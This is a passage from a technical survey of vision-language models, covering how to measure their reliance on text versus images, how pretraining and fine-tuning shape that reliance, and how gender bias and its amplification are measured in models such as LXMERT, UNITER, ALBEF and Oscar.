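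Two methods from 2026 keep more detail. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports separate effects for the image, the text and their interaction, and keeps their signs. If an image and text raise the score by 2 points only when both are present, it would assign both points to the interaction. MM-SHAP ignores signs, so it counts an image patch that raises an answer's score and another that lowers it as two contributions, even if they cancel out.

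*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) is closer to the original ablation. It measures the drop $D$ in the log-probability of a model's output after masking the image ($I$), the text ($T$) or both, then divides the joint effect using Shapley values. The image's contribution is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_I + D_{I \cup T} - D_T\big)$$

Suppose removing the image raises the loss by 1 bit, removing the text raises it by 5, and removing both raises it by 7. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the image contributes 1.5 bits and the text 5.5. These contributions are on the same scale because they concern the same output, unlike the losses for words and regions.

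### Pull towards the text-only answer

A large text share need not be a fault, since a model has to read the question to answer it. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, therefore measured something narrower: whether each input moves a model towards the answer it would give from the text alone. Let $p_{\text{LM}}$ be the model's distribution over answers without the image, $p_S$ its distribution with only the inputs in $S$, and $p_\emptyset$ its distribution with none of them. The payoff to be divided is

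$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{LM}}\,\|\,p_\emptyset) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{LM}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

A positive value means the inputs bring the model closer to its text-only answer. The final score, language prior bias (LPB), rises when the question's tokens move the model towards that answer and falls when the image moves it away. The fixed instructions in the prompt don't count as players, which avoids one problem with the MM-SHAP figures for generative models.

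Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine models on statements about pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96% for the lowest-scoring tenth of answers and 15% for the highest-scoring tenth. Part of this relationship comes from the test's design, because the common-sense answer is usually wrong and a model that stays close to it will usually be wrong too. On two less unusual benchmarks, the score predicted Qwen3-VL-8B's errors only moderately well, with areas under the curve of 0.63 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

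An intervention gives stronger evidence that the score captures a cause of errors. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on ordinary yes-or-no questions, with and without a penalty for a high score. The penalty raised accuracy on the common-sense test by an average of 4.5 points and improved seven of the eight models.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn against ranking models by their average scores, because the scoring scale depends on each model's own text-only answers. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models scored lower than the two smaller ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored much lower than earlier Qwen models of similar size. The researchers suggest that both model size and the training recipe can reduce the influence of the text-only answer. However, the released models differ in too many ways to attribute the lower scores to any one part of pretraining.

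## Attention analysis and single-modality tests of fine-tuned models

Attention weights let researchers compare how much a model attends to words and to images without altering the input. In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) measured how UNITER's classification token, which summarizes the input, divides its attention between the two. They tested the pretrained model on Flickr30k Entities without fine-tuning it.

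UNITER has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. For head $j$, the importance of a modality $M$ is

$$I_{M,j} = \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{1}(i \in M)\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the whole input sequence, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that the classification token gives to token $i$, and the indicator is 1 if that token belongs to $M$ and 0 otherwise. If a head gives 0.04 to each of 12 words and 0.01 to each of 36 image regions, the text scores 0.48 and the image scores 0.36. The remaining 0.16 goes to special tokens, which count toward neither score.

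Text scored higher than the image when summed over the heads, especially in the middle layers. A version of UNITER with random weights gave the image an average of 0.66 and the text 0.28, probably because the input has more regions than words, so training reversed the balance. Cao and colleagues conclude that text matters more in both single-stream and dual-stream models, but they measured this only on UNITER. In LXMERT, which is dual-stream, the classification token can't attend to both modalities at once.

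### What attention weights leave out

A high attention weight need not mean a large effect on the prediction. The output of a head is

$$o_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,W_j h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the current vector of token $i$ and $W_j$ is a learned matrix. A token with a large weight contributes little if $W_j h_i$ is close to zero, or if later layers make no use of what it adds.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights in text models with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when the word is removed. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) summarises the objection that attention can correlate only weakly with such measures and that different attention patterns can lead to similar predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained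 text classifiers and found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and that gradients sometimes predict it better. Cao and colleagues' scores are therefore some evidence of reliance on text, but they do not measure it.

### How image information can arrive through words

After the first layer, a word's vector can also contain information from the image, so a model can base its decision mainly on word vectors and still depend on the image. Suppose the word "dog" attends to the dog's region in layer 1, and the classification token attends only to words in layer 2. The image's importance score in layer 2 is zero, yet deleting the image changes the vector for "dog" and so can change the prediction. The scores can therefore be consistent with the ablation study by Frank and colleagues, in which removing the image clearly worsened word prediction, although the two also seem to conflict.

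Another result from Cao and colleagues appears to count against this explanation. They recorded the maximum attention weight between each image region and the phrase describing it. For animals, the weight was 0.285 from region to phrase and 0.137 from phrase to region. For people, the weights were 0.165 and 0.060. They took the lower phrase-to-region figures as indirect evidence that little visual information reaches the text.

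However, a word's attention is divided among dozens of regions, while a region's is divided among fewer words, so it is fairer to compare each weight with that of a randomly chosen pair. By this measure, the two directions are similar. Averaged over the seven reported categories, a matching pair received about 1.8 times the attention of a random pair from region to phrase and 1.6 times from phrase to region.

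More direct evidence comes from newer generative models, where researchers have blocked particular attention connections and measured the effect. This method is called attention knockout. As *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) explains, if blocking a connection greatly worsens performance, useful information was probably passing through it. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model failed completely when it could no longer pass image information to the words of the prompt. When researchers instead blocked the generated words from attending to the image, the model still reached an F1 score of 0.4, using only the image information already passed to the prompt's words.

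Wu and colleagues followed the same process through the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, using a four-way division of information like that of Amit and colleagues. By the last layer, about 82% of the information about the answer was unique to the question tokens and about 6% to the image tokens. As they had predicted, blocking attention from the question to the image left more information in the image tokens.

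The 82% they call "language-unique" is information held in the question tokens, including anything those tokens have absorbed from the image. It therefore doesn't measure how far the model relied on the wording of the question.

These experiments show that the explanation works in principle, but LLaVA's design makes it more likely to hold for LLaVA than for UNITER. LLaVA's image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so the model can only combine the two at the text tokens. In UNITER, words and image regions can attend to each other. A direct test would block attention from words to regions in a trained UNITER while letting the classification token attend to everything.

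Fine-tuning is another source of apparent conflict between the studies. The models in *Perceptual Score* had been fine-tuned to answer VQA questions, and they mostly depended more on the question than on the image. The models in the ablation study had only been pretrained. Some of the difference in results may also come from the questions.

### The same problem as a picture, a caption or both

To compare text and images fairly, a test should give a model the same information in each. *TRAVLR* (Chow, Tan and Kan, 2021) does this with coloured shapes on a six-by-six grid. A caption lists every shape and its position, as in "There is a red circle at A 1", so either the picture or the caption is enough to judge whether a statement is true. The statements cover relative position, counting, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and comparisons of two quantities.

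Chow and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each task, using 32,000 examples for position and 8,000 for the others. They trained separate copies on images, captions or both, then tested each copy on all three. The test scenes used combinations absent from training, such as new pairs of quantities. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false statements. Random guessing scores about 50, and always giving the same answer scores about 33.

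Each cell below lists the scores for image only, caption only and both, in that order, for models tested on the same form of input they were trained on.

| Model | Position | Counting | Quantifiers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 66 / 94 / 71 | 77 / 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 / 100 | 59 / 100 / 100 |
| UNITER | 90 / 92 / 71 | 77 / 99 / 99 | 95 / 99 / 99 | 63 / 69 / 64 |
| LXMERT | 99 / 34 / 34 | 83 / 60 / 55 | 97 / 93 / 51 | 63 / 53 / 57 |
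| ALBEF | 48 / 98 / 93 | 59 / 100 / 100 | 66 / 100 / 100 | 42 / 98 / 99 |

LXMERT did best from images on three tasks and came within a point of the best on the fourth, comparison, but it did worst from captions on all four. The other models did better from captions. These averages omit runs that failed to beat chance, unless all three runs failed, so they can hide instability. For example, only one of UNITER's three runs learned the position task from captions.

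No model could transfer what it had learned from one form to the other. This is clearest in the quantifier task, because most models had learned it well from images.

| Trained on | Tested on | VisualBERT | UNITER | LXMERT | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Caption | 45.1 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 43.9 |
| Caption | Image | 49.2 | 48.6 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| Both | Image | 49.5 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 47.7 |
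| Both | Caption | 100.0 | 97.9 | 33.9 | 100.0 |
| Image | Both | 60.9 | 54.0 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Caption | Both | 100.0 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

Training the best-performing models for 20 more epochs on 200 examples of the other form didn't help. This failure is narrow. Ordinary captions rarely give grid coordinates, so the models had little opportunity during pretraining to learn to connect "B 2" with a place in a picture. They might still connect the word "dog" with a picture of a dog.

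Chow and colleagues conclude that all four models have a strong bias towards text. For example, UNITER scored 95.1 on images after training on images alone, but 48.1 after training on images and captions together. The evidence for LXMERT is weaker. None of its runs on this task learned anything from the combined input, so its low score on images doesn't show that it relied on the captions instead.

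Even for the other models, the bias may not come from pretraining. A TRAVLR caption names every object, but a model has to find and identify the objects in a picture itself. During fine-tuning, a model can solve the task from the easier caption, and using the picture as well would then do little to improve its performance.

An experiment with the fine-tuning data supports this. Chow and colleagues trained the models on a mixture in which half the examples had both an image and a caption, a quarter had only the image and a quarter only the caption. On the quantifier task, UNITER's score from images alone rose from 48.1 to 75.0, VisualBERT's from 49.5 to 66.3 and LXMERT's from 49.0 to 64.7, while ALBEF's barely changed. Pretraining was unchanged, so the fine-tuning data must have caused much of the earlier failure on images. When given both the image and the caption, though, most models still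 did about as well as with the caption alone.

### What pretraining contributed

The differences between models have another explanation. Chow and colleagues repeated some tests with the versions of LXMERT, UNITER and VisualBERT from the VOLTA comparison. These versions were all initialized with BERT's weights and pretrained on the same corpus with the same three losses. The table shows scores on the counting task, averaged over three runs.

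| Model | Captions, original | Captions, VOLTA | Images, original | Images, VOLTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 60.0 | 97.9 | 82.9 | 73.4 |
| UNITER | 99.0 | 98.7 | 77.1 | 85.9 |
| VisualBERT | 100.0 | 99.4 | 77.4 | 81.7 |

LXMERT gained 38 points from captions and lost its lead from images, so its architecture can't explain its original weakness with text. Chow and colleagues attribute that weakness to the original model's lack of BERT weights. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the text vectors of pretrained models to detect, for instance, whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy was 87.0% for BERT, 81.6% for UNITER, which started from BERT, and 64.9% for LXMERT, which did not.

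Starting weights are the most plausible cause, but the two versions of LXMERT also differ in corpus and losses. Pretraining LXMERT on its original corpus, initialized with BERT's weights, and then fine-tuning it on TRAVLR captions would show whether the starting weights are responsible.

The cause of the original LXMERT's strength with images is harder to identify. Chow and colleagues suggest its larger corpus, the questions in that corpus or its question-answering loss as possible causes. With 8,000 examples of the position task, the original scored 99.0 and the VOLTA version scored 62.3, but they fine-tuned the original with a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for some of the gap. On the counting task, where the learning rates were equal, the gap was 9.5 points.

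### Matched sentences without fine-tuning

Directly testing a pretrained model avoids the effects of a fine-tuning dataset. In *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?*, Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues (2022) used the models' own image-text matching scores to choose between two sentences, such as "A girl is sitting" and "A man is sitting". The picture shows a girl sitting and a man who isn't, so the model has to connect the action with the right person, not just recognise a girl, a man and someone sitting.

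Each example has a counterpart in which the other sentence is correct. A model scores a point only if it gets both right, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the image prefers the same sentence both times and scores zero, which makes the test unusually good at excluding language priors.

Nikolaus and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for the test. They used only pretrained models, except for Oscar, whose pretraining compares tags instead of captions, so they used a version already fine-tuned for image-text retrieval. They also cropped each picture to the person in question, so the models did not have to connect the right person with the action.

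| Model | Full picture, original | Cropped, original | Full picture, VOLTA | Cropped, VOLTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 57% | 69% | 20% | 56% |
| UNITER | 54% | 64% | 24% | 63% |
| ViLBERT | 28% | 66% | 27% | 66% |
| Oscar | 32% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

Most models could match the individual words to a picture but were close to chance when they had to combine them. The original LXMERT and UNITER did much better but lost that advantage when pretrained with the common recipe. As with TRAVLR, changing the pretraining had a large effect on the same architecture.

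Nikolaus and colleagues credit the original recipes' more descriptive text and an extra loss that ties text to images more closely. This loss was question answering for LXMERT and word-region alignment for UNITER. The VOLTA recipe removed both features at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. ViLBERT's results fit either explanation, since both versions learned from Conceptual Captions without an extra loss and both were near chance.

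Language priors explain little of the variation. Nikolaus and colleagues compared the matching scores with the probability a text-only model assigned to each sentence. They found no significant correlation for LXMERT and very small positive correlations for the other models.

### Counting and frequent numbers

LXMERT's choices in a counting test depended much more on how common an answer was. In *Seeing past words*, Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues (2020) took "how many" questions about photographs from the Visual7W dataset and turned them into statements such as "There are 4 zebras visible". They hid the number and had LXMERT predict it, without fine-tuning the model on their data. They also had a version of LXMERT fine-tuned on VQA 2.0 answer the original questions.

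| Correct number | Pretrained LXMERT | LXMERT fine-tuned on VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 32.8% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 15.6% |

In a more balanced version of the test, where fewer questions had "two" as the correct answer, "two" made up 51% of the pretrained model's wrong answers. This suggests that the bias towards "two" comes from the model rather than the test's mix of answers.

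Fine-tuning changed the pattern, but the table does not isolate its effect. The pretrained model chose only among words for quantities, while the fine-tuned one could give any common VQA answer. The pretrained model had also already seen many questions, because LXMERT's last ten epochs of pretraining included question answering, with Visual7W's training questions among the data. For this model, pretraining on images and captions therefore partly overlaps with learning the patterns of a question dataset.

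ViLBERT's pretraining included no such questions. Without fine-tuning, it ranked the correct number above a wrong one in 49% to 57% of comparisons, depending on the test's format and balance, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on the counting data raised this to about 77% on the ordinary test.

Parcalabescu and colleagues then fine-tuned ViLBERT only on examples whose correct answer was even, and tested it on examples whose correct answer was odd. It ranked the correct number higher in 13% to 18% of comparisons. This is a failure to generalise, as they say, but a score so far below chance also suggests that the model had learned to reject odd numbers regardless of the image.

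### Telling pretraining from fine-tuning data

The even-and-odd experiment shows how quickly a fine-tuning dataset can create a language prior. VQA 2.0 can also create one, though less visibly. As Parcalabescu and Frank note, "two" is the most frequent answer to its "how many" questions, so a model that can't count the objects lowers its loss by learning to answer "two". In *Perceptual Score*, models answered yes-or-no questions accurately while mostly ignoring the image.

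Separating this effect from that of pretraining requires varying both. Let $b(P,F)$ be the share of "how many" questions that a model wrongly answers with "two", after pretraining $P$ and fine-tuning on dataset $F$. With identical fine-tuning, the effect of pretraining is

$$\Delta_P = b(P_1,F) - b(P_0,F)$$

where $P_1$ includes image-text pretraining and $P_0$ does not. The effect of the fine-tuning data is the change in $b$ when $P$ stays the same and $F$ changes from ordinary VQA questions to a set in which each number is equally common.

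Suppose a pretrained model wrongly answers "two" to 30% of questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% after balanced fine-tuning, while the control does so for 28% and 10%. The fine-tuning questions then account for 18 points and pretraining for 2. If the pretrained model instead stayed at 28% after balanced fine-tuning while the control fell to 10%, most of the remaining preference would come from pretraining.

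A control without image-text pretraining may show a stronger prior simply because it recognises fewer objects and guesses more often. Comparing two pretraining corpora that lead to similar accuracy but contain different proportions of each number would avoid this problem.

*Effect of Visual Extensions on Natural Language Understanding in Vision-and-Language Models* (2021) ran the pretraining half of this comparison for language skills. It fine-tuned the five VOLTA architectures, each with and without image-text pretraining and all starting from BERT's weights, on GLUE, a collection of nine English language tasks. Since GLUE has no images, every model received a plain black one.

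| Architecture | Without image-text pretraining | With image-text pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| UNITER | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| VL-BERT | 39.5 | 72.4 |
| ViLBERT | 75.6 | 70.9 |
| LXMERT | 78.4 | 70.5 |

BERT itself scored 77.3. Adding the layers and inputs for images did little harm in four of the five architectures, but pretraining those four on image-text pairs lowered their scores by 4.7 to 7.9 points. VL-BERT is the exception, perhaps because it adds an image vector to every word, which disrupts BERT's word vectors until pretraining adapts the network to it.

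The fine-tuning data were the same in both columns, so they can't explain the drop. The short captions could have overwritten some of what BERT knew, as may have happened with MM-IMDB's plot outlines, so the images may not be the cause. Fine-tuning Frank and colleagues' text-only control on GLUE would show how much of the loss comes from the captions' language.

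## Gender bias measured before and after fine-tuning

Pretraining on images and captions can change what a model associates with men and women, as well as how well it handles English. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, measured this change by comparing VL-BERT with text-only BERT. They used captions such as "The man is drinking beer", hid the object word and recorded the probability of the right object. Their score for an object $E$ and a gender $g$ is

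$$S(E,g) = \ln\frac{P(E \mid g)}{P(E \mid g_N)}$$

where $g_N$ is a neutral reference. Changing the reference separates three sources of bias:

- **Pretraining:** VL-BERT and BERT receive the same gendered caption without an image, and BERT's probability is the reference.
- **Language context:** VL-BERT receives a photograph with a caption about a man or a woman, and the reference is the same caption about a "person".
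- **Visual context:** the caption mentions a "person" and the photograph shows a man or a woman. The reference is the caption without a photograph.

The object's bias is the women's score minus the men's. Suppose the probability of "purse" is 0.12 when the caption mentions a woman, 0.06 for a person and 0.01 for a man. The language scores are then 0.69 for women and −1.79 for men, so the bias is 2.48 towards women.

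Srinivasan and Bisk tested six objects, with six photographs of men and six of women for each. A woman in either the caption or the photograph made "purse" and "apron" more likely than a man did, and a man made "briefcase" and "beer" more likely. "Suit" and "wine" showed little difference. In some cases, the stereotype affected the prediction more than the object in the picture did. The visual scores are less certain than the language scores because, with so few photographs, those of men and women may also differ in how clearly they show the object.

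The pretraining comparison used 40 objects that a majority of ten survey respondents had called stereotypically masculine or feminine. Most of these objects leaned more towards men in VL-BERT than in BERT. This shift strengthened some stereotypes, making "briefcase" more masculine, but weakened others, making "purse" less feminine. "Cigar" moved the other way, with VL-BERT linking it to men less strongly than BERT did. The shift towards men could come entirely from the wording of captions rather than from the images. Frank and colleagues' text-only control, a BERT trained on captions, would help separate the two.

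### Photographs that contradict a stereotype

*Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) tested whether photographs could correct biased associations in VisualBERT and ViLBERT before fine-tuning. It adapted embedding association tests, which measure whether the vectors for one group lie closer to certain attributes than another group's do. The tests give an effect size in standard deviations, where zero means no bias.

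The table shows the association between gender and occupation in sentence vectors. The second column of scores uses only photographs of the group being tested, so the photographs show women lawyers when the test compares "woman" with "lawyer". The last column measures how much the association changes when the photographs show the other gender.

| Model and source of images | All photographs | Photographs of the same group | Effect of changing the gender shown |
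|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT, Google Images | 0.98 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| ViLBERT, Google Images | 1.82 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| VisualBERT, COCO | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| ViLBERT, Conceptual Captions | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.80 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that the biases come mostly from language and that contrary visual evidence does little to remove them. The Google Images results fit this conclusion well, but on Conceptual Captions the gender in the photograph had a very large effect on ViLBERT. That test used only 171 images, compared with 960 from Google Images. VisualBERT's bias nearly disappeared on COCO, its own pretraining corpus, so the score depends heavily on the test images as well as on the model.

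### Bias amplification in two directions

Ross and colleagues left open the effect of fine-tuning. Cabello and colleagues addressed it by measuring bias amplification, the amount by which a model's predictions exaggerate a correlation in its data. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) had introduced a metric that separates two ways this can happen. A person's gender can influence which object or activity a model predicts, or the object can influence which gender it predicts.

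Let $A$ be the set of groups and $T$ the set of objects or activities. The metric is

$$\text{BiasAmp} = \frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a \in A,\, t \in T} \big[\,y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\,\big]$$

Here $y_{at}$ is 1 if group $a$ and object $t$ occur together more often than chance in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The two directions differ in $\Delta_{at}$, where a hat marks a prediction:

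$$\Delta_{at}^{A \to T} = P(\hat{t} \mid a) - P(t \mid a), \qquad \Delta_{at}^{T \to A} = P(\hat{a} \mid t) - P(a \mid t)$$

Suppose a dataset has 40 photographs of women and 40 of men, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men are painting. A model predicts "painting" for 34 of the women and 8 of the men. The rate for women rises from 0.75 to 0.85, and the rate for men falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Both changes exaggerate the existing pattern, so the score from gender to activity is the average of 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.075.

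Of the 40 photographs of people painting, 30 show women. If the model labels 36 of the 40 as women, women's share rises by 0.15 and men's falls by the same amount, so the score from activity to gender is 0.15.

According to an earlier metric, a classifier trained on COCO amplified the link between men and keyboards, because men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky showed that the classifier predicted "man" too often in images with keyboards, but predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men.

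A score of zero means that a model reproduces the correlations in its data, which may be stereotyped, and a negative score means that it weakens those correlations. Averaging can also hide large effects of opposite sign. Wang and Russakovsky recommend confidence intervals because the scores can vary greatly between training runs with similar accuracy.

### An extra epoch without gendered words

Cabello and colleagues studied LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, a 2022 model that can also generate text. They used both the original LXMERT, pretrained on 180,000 images, and the VOLTA version, pretrained on Conceptual Captions. The two corpora do not overlap, and Cabello and colleagues treat the pair as a controlled comparison of training data, although the versions also differ in starting weights and losses.

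The better-controlled comparison is between each model and a copy pretrained for one more epoch. In this epoch, Cabello and colleagues replaced gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, so "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". They gradually raised the probability of a neutral caption from 15% to 100%, because they expected a sudden change to make the models forget what they had learned. They also trained copies for an extra epoch on ordinary captions, and found that the original LXMERT performed better after the neutral epoch mainly because of the additional training.

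Images were labeled male, female or neutral based on the words in their captions, and images whose captions mentioned both men and women were discarded. On COCO, these labels agreed with separate human annotations for only 66.3% of images.

The intrinsic test hides gendered words and pronouns and records the gender of the model's most likely replacement. It then calculates bias amplification from objects to gender for the 100 nouns that most often occur with gendered words.

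| Model | Source of neutral captions | Tested on COCO: before, after | Tested on Conceptual Captions: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, original | COCO | −0.0359, −0.0008 | −0.0346, −0.0062 |
| LXMERT, VOLTA | Conceptual Captions | −0.0617, −0.0014 | −0.0007, −0.0002 |
| ALBEF, 14 million images | COCO | −0.0742, −0.0517 | −0.0182, −0.0367 |
| ALBEF, 14 million images | Conceptual Captions | −0.0742, −0.0792 | −0.0182, −0.0570 |

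Every score in the table was negative before the neutral epoch, meaning that the models predicted weaker links between gender and objects than the data contained. After the neutral epoch, LXMERT's predictions matched the data almost exactly, while ALBEF's scores moved further below zero in three of four cases. Cabello and colleagues describe the neutral epoch as reducing bias, but it had opposite effects on the two architectures, and moving towards zero is an improvement only if the goal is to match the data.

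Gender-neutral words rose from about 20% to 37% of the original LXMERT's predictions. Its precision and recall also improved, but a neutral word counted as correct for any image. A model could therefore score better by answering "person" more often, even if it still linked skateboards with men.

### Answers and search results after fine-tuning

Cabello and colleagues fine-tuned each original model and its neutral counterpart on the same tasks. For VQA 2.0 and GQA, they measured amplification from gender to answers on questions that mention people, excluding yes-or-no and numerical answers. They found that the neutral epoch had no consistent effect. On GQA, for example, it reduced amplification in the larger ALBEF but increased it in BLIP.

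The evidence is best for LXMERT, which was fine-tuned with six seeds per task. For VQA 2.0 questions about women, the original version's average score was −0.0497 without the neutral epoch and −0.0538 with it, with standard deviations of 0.0053 and 0.0034. Across both versions of LXMERT, both datasets and all three groups, no average changed by more than the larger of its two standard deviations. Any effect of the neutral epoch on LXMERT's answers was small compared with the variation between fine-tuning runs.

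When given captions that mention no gender and searching Flickr30k, all the models mostly retrieved images labelled neutral, but they returned about twice as many images of men as of women, whatever their intrinsic scores. The validation set has 345 images labelled male and 207 labelled female, a ratio of 1.67, so much of the imbalance would appear even if a model chose among these images at random.

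### Gaps between groups

A model can perform worse for one group without amplifying any association, so Cabello and colleagues also compared accuracy across the male, female and neutral groups. They define the group gap as the difference between the highest and lowest of the three accuracies. The table shows the gaps on VQA 2.0 in percentage points, and the difference between the male and female groups calculated from the same results.

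| Model | Source of neutral captions | Group gap: before, after | Men minus women: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, original | COCO | 4.8, 1.5 | 1.2, 1.5 |
| LXMERT, VOLTA | Conceptual Captions | 6.0, 2.4 | 1.9, 2.4 |
| ALBEF, 4 million images | COCO | 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| ALBEF, 4 million images | Conceptual Captions | 1.4, 1.3 | 1.4, 1.3 |
| ALBEF, 14 million images | COCO | 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.1 |
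| ALBEF, 14 million images | Conceptual Captions | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.8 |
| BLIP | COCO | 1.4, 1.2 | 1.4, 1.2 |

The paper's text is inconsistent about LXMERT. One sentence reports that the original version's gap fell by 4.5 points, but another reports that LXMERT's gap on VQA 2.0 grew slightly after the neutral epoch. In the table, the gap shrank by 3.3 points in the original version and 3.6 in the VOLTA version.

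This improvement came from questions that mention no gender. Accuracy on them rose from 72.7% to 79.3% in the original LXMERT and from 62.4% to 70.1% in the VOLTA version. The difference between men and women grew slightly in both. Practice with words such as "person" may have helped, but so may the longer training. The group results can't separate the two because they leave out the copies that trained for an extra epoch on ordinary captions. For ALBEF and BLIP, the changes are at most 0.2 points in single runs.

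Cabello and colleagues also report smaller gaps for most models in both directions of retrieval, but their results show this only for image search. The neutral epoch narrowed the gap in five of seven comparisons when models searched for images and in three of seven when they searched for captions. Sampling error is considerable, since a retrieval score of 62% on 207 images of women has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. The image-search gap for the VOLTA version of LXMERT narrowed from 8.2 to 5.0 points, but the model's scores fell for all three groups, and most for women.

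### Whether the two stages are independent

Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias amplification in pretraining is independent of bias amplification after fine-tuning. They relate this to earlier work on the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that biases in a pretrained language model lead to harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies retrieval without fine-tuning, cites a 2022 test of this hypothesis in which reducing intrinsic bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory outcomes. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found a correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias in text models but traced it mainly to the fine-tuning data.

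Contrary evidence comes from *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to reduce bias on one task, reset its classification layer and fine-tuned it again on another task without further mitigation. Cabello and colleagues cite this work as showing that the reduction can transfer.

The experiment supports the conclusion that one extra epoch of neutral captions did not reliably change amplification in question answering, which is narrower than independence. Before fine-tuning, the metric measured how objects affect the choice of gendered words, but afterwards it was used in the other direction, to measure how gendered words affect the choice of answers. The neutral epoch taught the models to write "person" more often, but it may have left their response to "woman" in a question almost unchanged, because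 the neutral captions no longer contained that word.

Srinivasan and Bisk's language-context score would suit the question-answering test better, since it measures how a gendered word affects the prediction of an object. Applying it to LXMERT before and after the neutral epoch would show whether that epoch had changed the relevant association. If it hadn't, the lack of an effect after fine-tuning would be weak evidence about transfer.

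The two versions of LXMERT also differ after fine-tuning by more than chance would explain. For GQA questions about women, the average extrinsic score was −0.0477 for the original and −0.0935 for the VOLTA version, with standard deviations of about 0.01. Pretraining therefore seems to affect extrinsic scores, possibly through accuracy. The original LXMERT was pretrained on GQA's validation questions and answered about 85% correctly, compared with about 65% for the VOLTA version. A model that makes fewer errors can deviate less from the correlations in the data.

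The study also covers only three architectures, too few to estimate a correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning, and it reports no intrinsic score for BLIP. Most results come from single runs. LXMERT has six, but they vary only the fine-tuning seed, and the pretraining seed could matter too.

### Gender in Oscar's captions

Image captioning gives an example of the two directions diverging within one model. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) developed a metric called LIC. They removed gendered words from captions and trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person in the photograph from the remaining words. Each caption's score is the classifier's confidence if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong. LIC is the average score on a model's captions minus the average on human captions of the same images,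 so a positive value means that the model added bias.

Hirota and colleagues retrained nine captioning models on COCO. The table compares six of them. Gender errors are captions that name the wrong gender.

| Captioning model | LIC | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 3.7 | 14.3% |
| Transformer | 8.7 | 3.6% |
| UpDn | 9.0 | 3.7% |
| Oscar | 9.2 | 1.4% |
| NIC+ | 7.2 | 12.9% |
| NIC+Equalizer | 11.8 | 7.7% |

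NIC+Equalizer is NIC+ with an added loss that makes the model base gendered words on the image region showing the person. The added loss reduced gender errors but increased bias in the rest of the caption. Wang and Russakovsky noticed the same trade-off in individual Equalizer captions, which named the right gender but introduced stereotyped errors about the scene.

Oscar had the fewest gender errors of all nine models and the second-highest LIC. Its image-text pretraining may not explain the high LIC, because UpDn and the plain Transformer scored almost the same without such pretraining. The ranking depends on the classifier. When Hirota and colleagues replaced the classifier's text encoder with a fine-tuned BERT, Oscar scored 4.9 and the Transformer 5.9, while NIC fell to −0.8. They consider LIC robust because the overall trend stayed the same, but *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with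 a Woman?* (2025) cites later work that found LIC inconsistent across encoders.

Hirota and colleagues also covered parts of the photographs and measured the classifier's score on the resulting captions. They treat a score of 25 as unbiased. Oscar's score fell from 48.5 to 46.2 when the object most correlated with gender was covered, to 39.7 when the person was covered, and to 39.0 when both were. They conclude that the language model itself is a major source of bias.

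This conclusion has a problem. The classifier predicts the gender of the person in a particular photograph, and a caption can reveal that gender only if the image gave the model some clue. The clue may have come from the rest of the scene, such as a kitchen or a baseball field. Alternatively, the classifier may be overconfident. If it were right half the time with an average confidence of 78%, it would score 39 without having learned anything about gender. Covering the whole photograph would help distinguish these explanations.

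### From base models to instruction-tuned models

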